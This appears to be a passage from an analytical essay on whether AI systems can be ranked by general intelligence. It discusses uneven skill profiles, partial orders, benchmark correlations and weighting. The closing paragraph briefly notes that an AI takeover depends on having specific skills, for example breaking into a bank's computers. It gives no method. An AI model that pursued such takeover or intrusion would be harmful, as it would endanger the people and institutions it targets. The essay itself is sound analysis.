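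Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider people a poor standard because human abilities are also uneven. We learn languages easily, but we can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also question whether humans are truly general in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", far better than people at some things and worse at others, with errors that few people would make.

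If they are right, we can still rank some pairs of systems. Suppose three systems score 3, 5 and 4 on one skill and 3, 4 and 6 on another. The second and third both beat the first on each skill, so any sensible weighting puts the first system last. The second beats the third only if the first skill gets more than two thirds of the weight. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs are ranked and others aren't. Fewer pairs can be ranked as we add skills, because a single skill at which the weaker system wins is enough to leave a pair unranked. The curve of returns needs a complete order for its horizontal axis, even if we allow any spacing between the points.

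The best evidence against this view is that scores on different tests tend to rise together. Legg and Hutter report wide agreement that standard human intelligence tests all measure approximately the same thing, and that the results predict academic performance. AI models show a similar pattern. The Epoch Capabilities Index method gives each model a single number, which explains about 86% of the variation in benchmark scores. That figure somewhat overstates how much the single number explains, because part of the variation comes from some benchmarks being harder than others.

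The choice of weights matters less when skills are positively correlated. Suppose one person counts reasoning twice as much as memory and another does the reverse, with both skills measured on scales of equal spread. If the skills have a correlation of 0.8, the two overall scores have a correlation of 0.98, and the two people will rarely disagree about who is more intelligent. If the skills are uncorrelated, the overall scores have a correlation of 0.80, and the two people will disagree much more often. So a rough ranking is reasonable within a group whose abilities rise together, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's "equally plausible" formulas would mostly give similar rankings.

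The ranking may not hold outside that group. Among phones sold over the past twenty years, camera quality correlates strongly with storage because manufacturers improved both, but someone could still build a phone with a superb camera and almost no storage. AI models may score well on everything for a similar reason, since newer ones have had more compute, better data and better training methods. Benchmark designers also choose tasks that people care about, and developers work on those tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow that IQ tests may track some broader set of abilities in humans, but point out that language models already score above the human average on such tests without having all of those abilities.

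The two sides are also partly talking about different skills. Chilson and Schwitzgebel include seeing, grasping objects and responding to emotional cues, which most written tests leave out. Even if every test ranked all agents in the same order, we still would not know how far apart they are.

Whether an AI system could take over depends less on its overall rank than on whether it has the particular skills it needs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against dismissing a system because it makes one ridiculous mistake, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. A system that makes that mistake could still break into a bank's computers, though the mistake would be enough to stop it if its plan required recognising strawberries.
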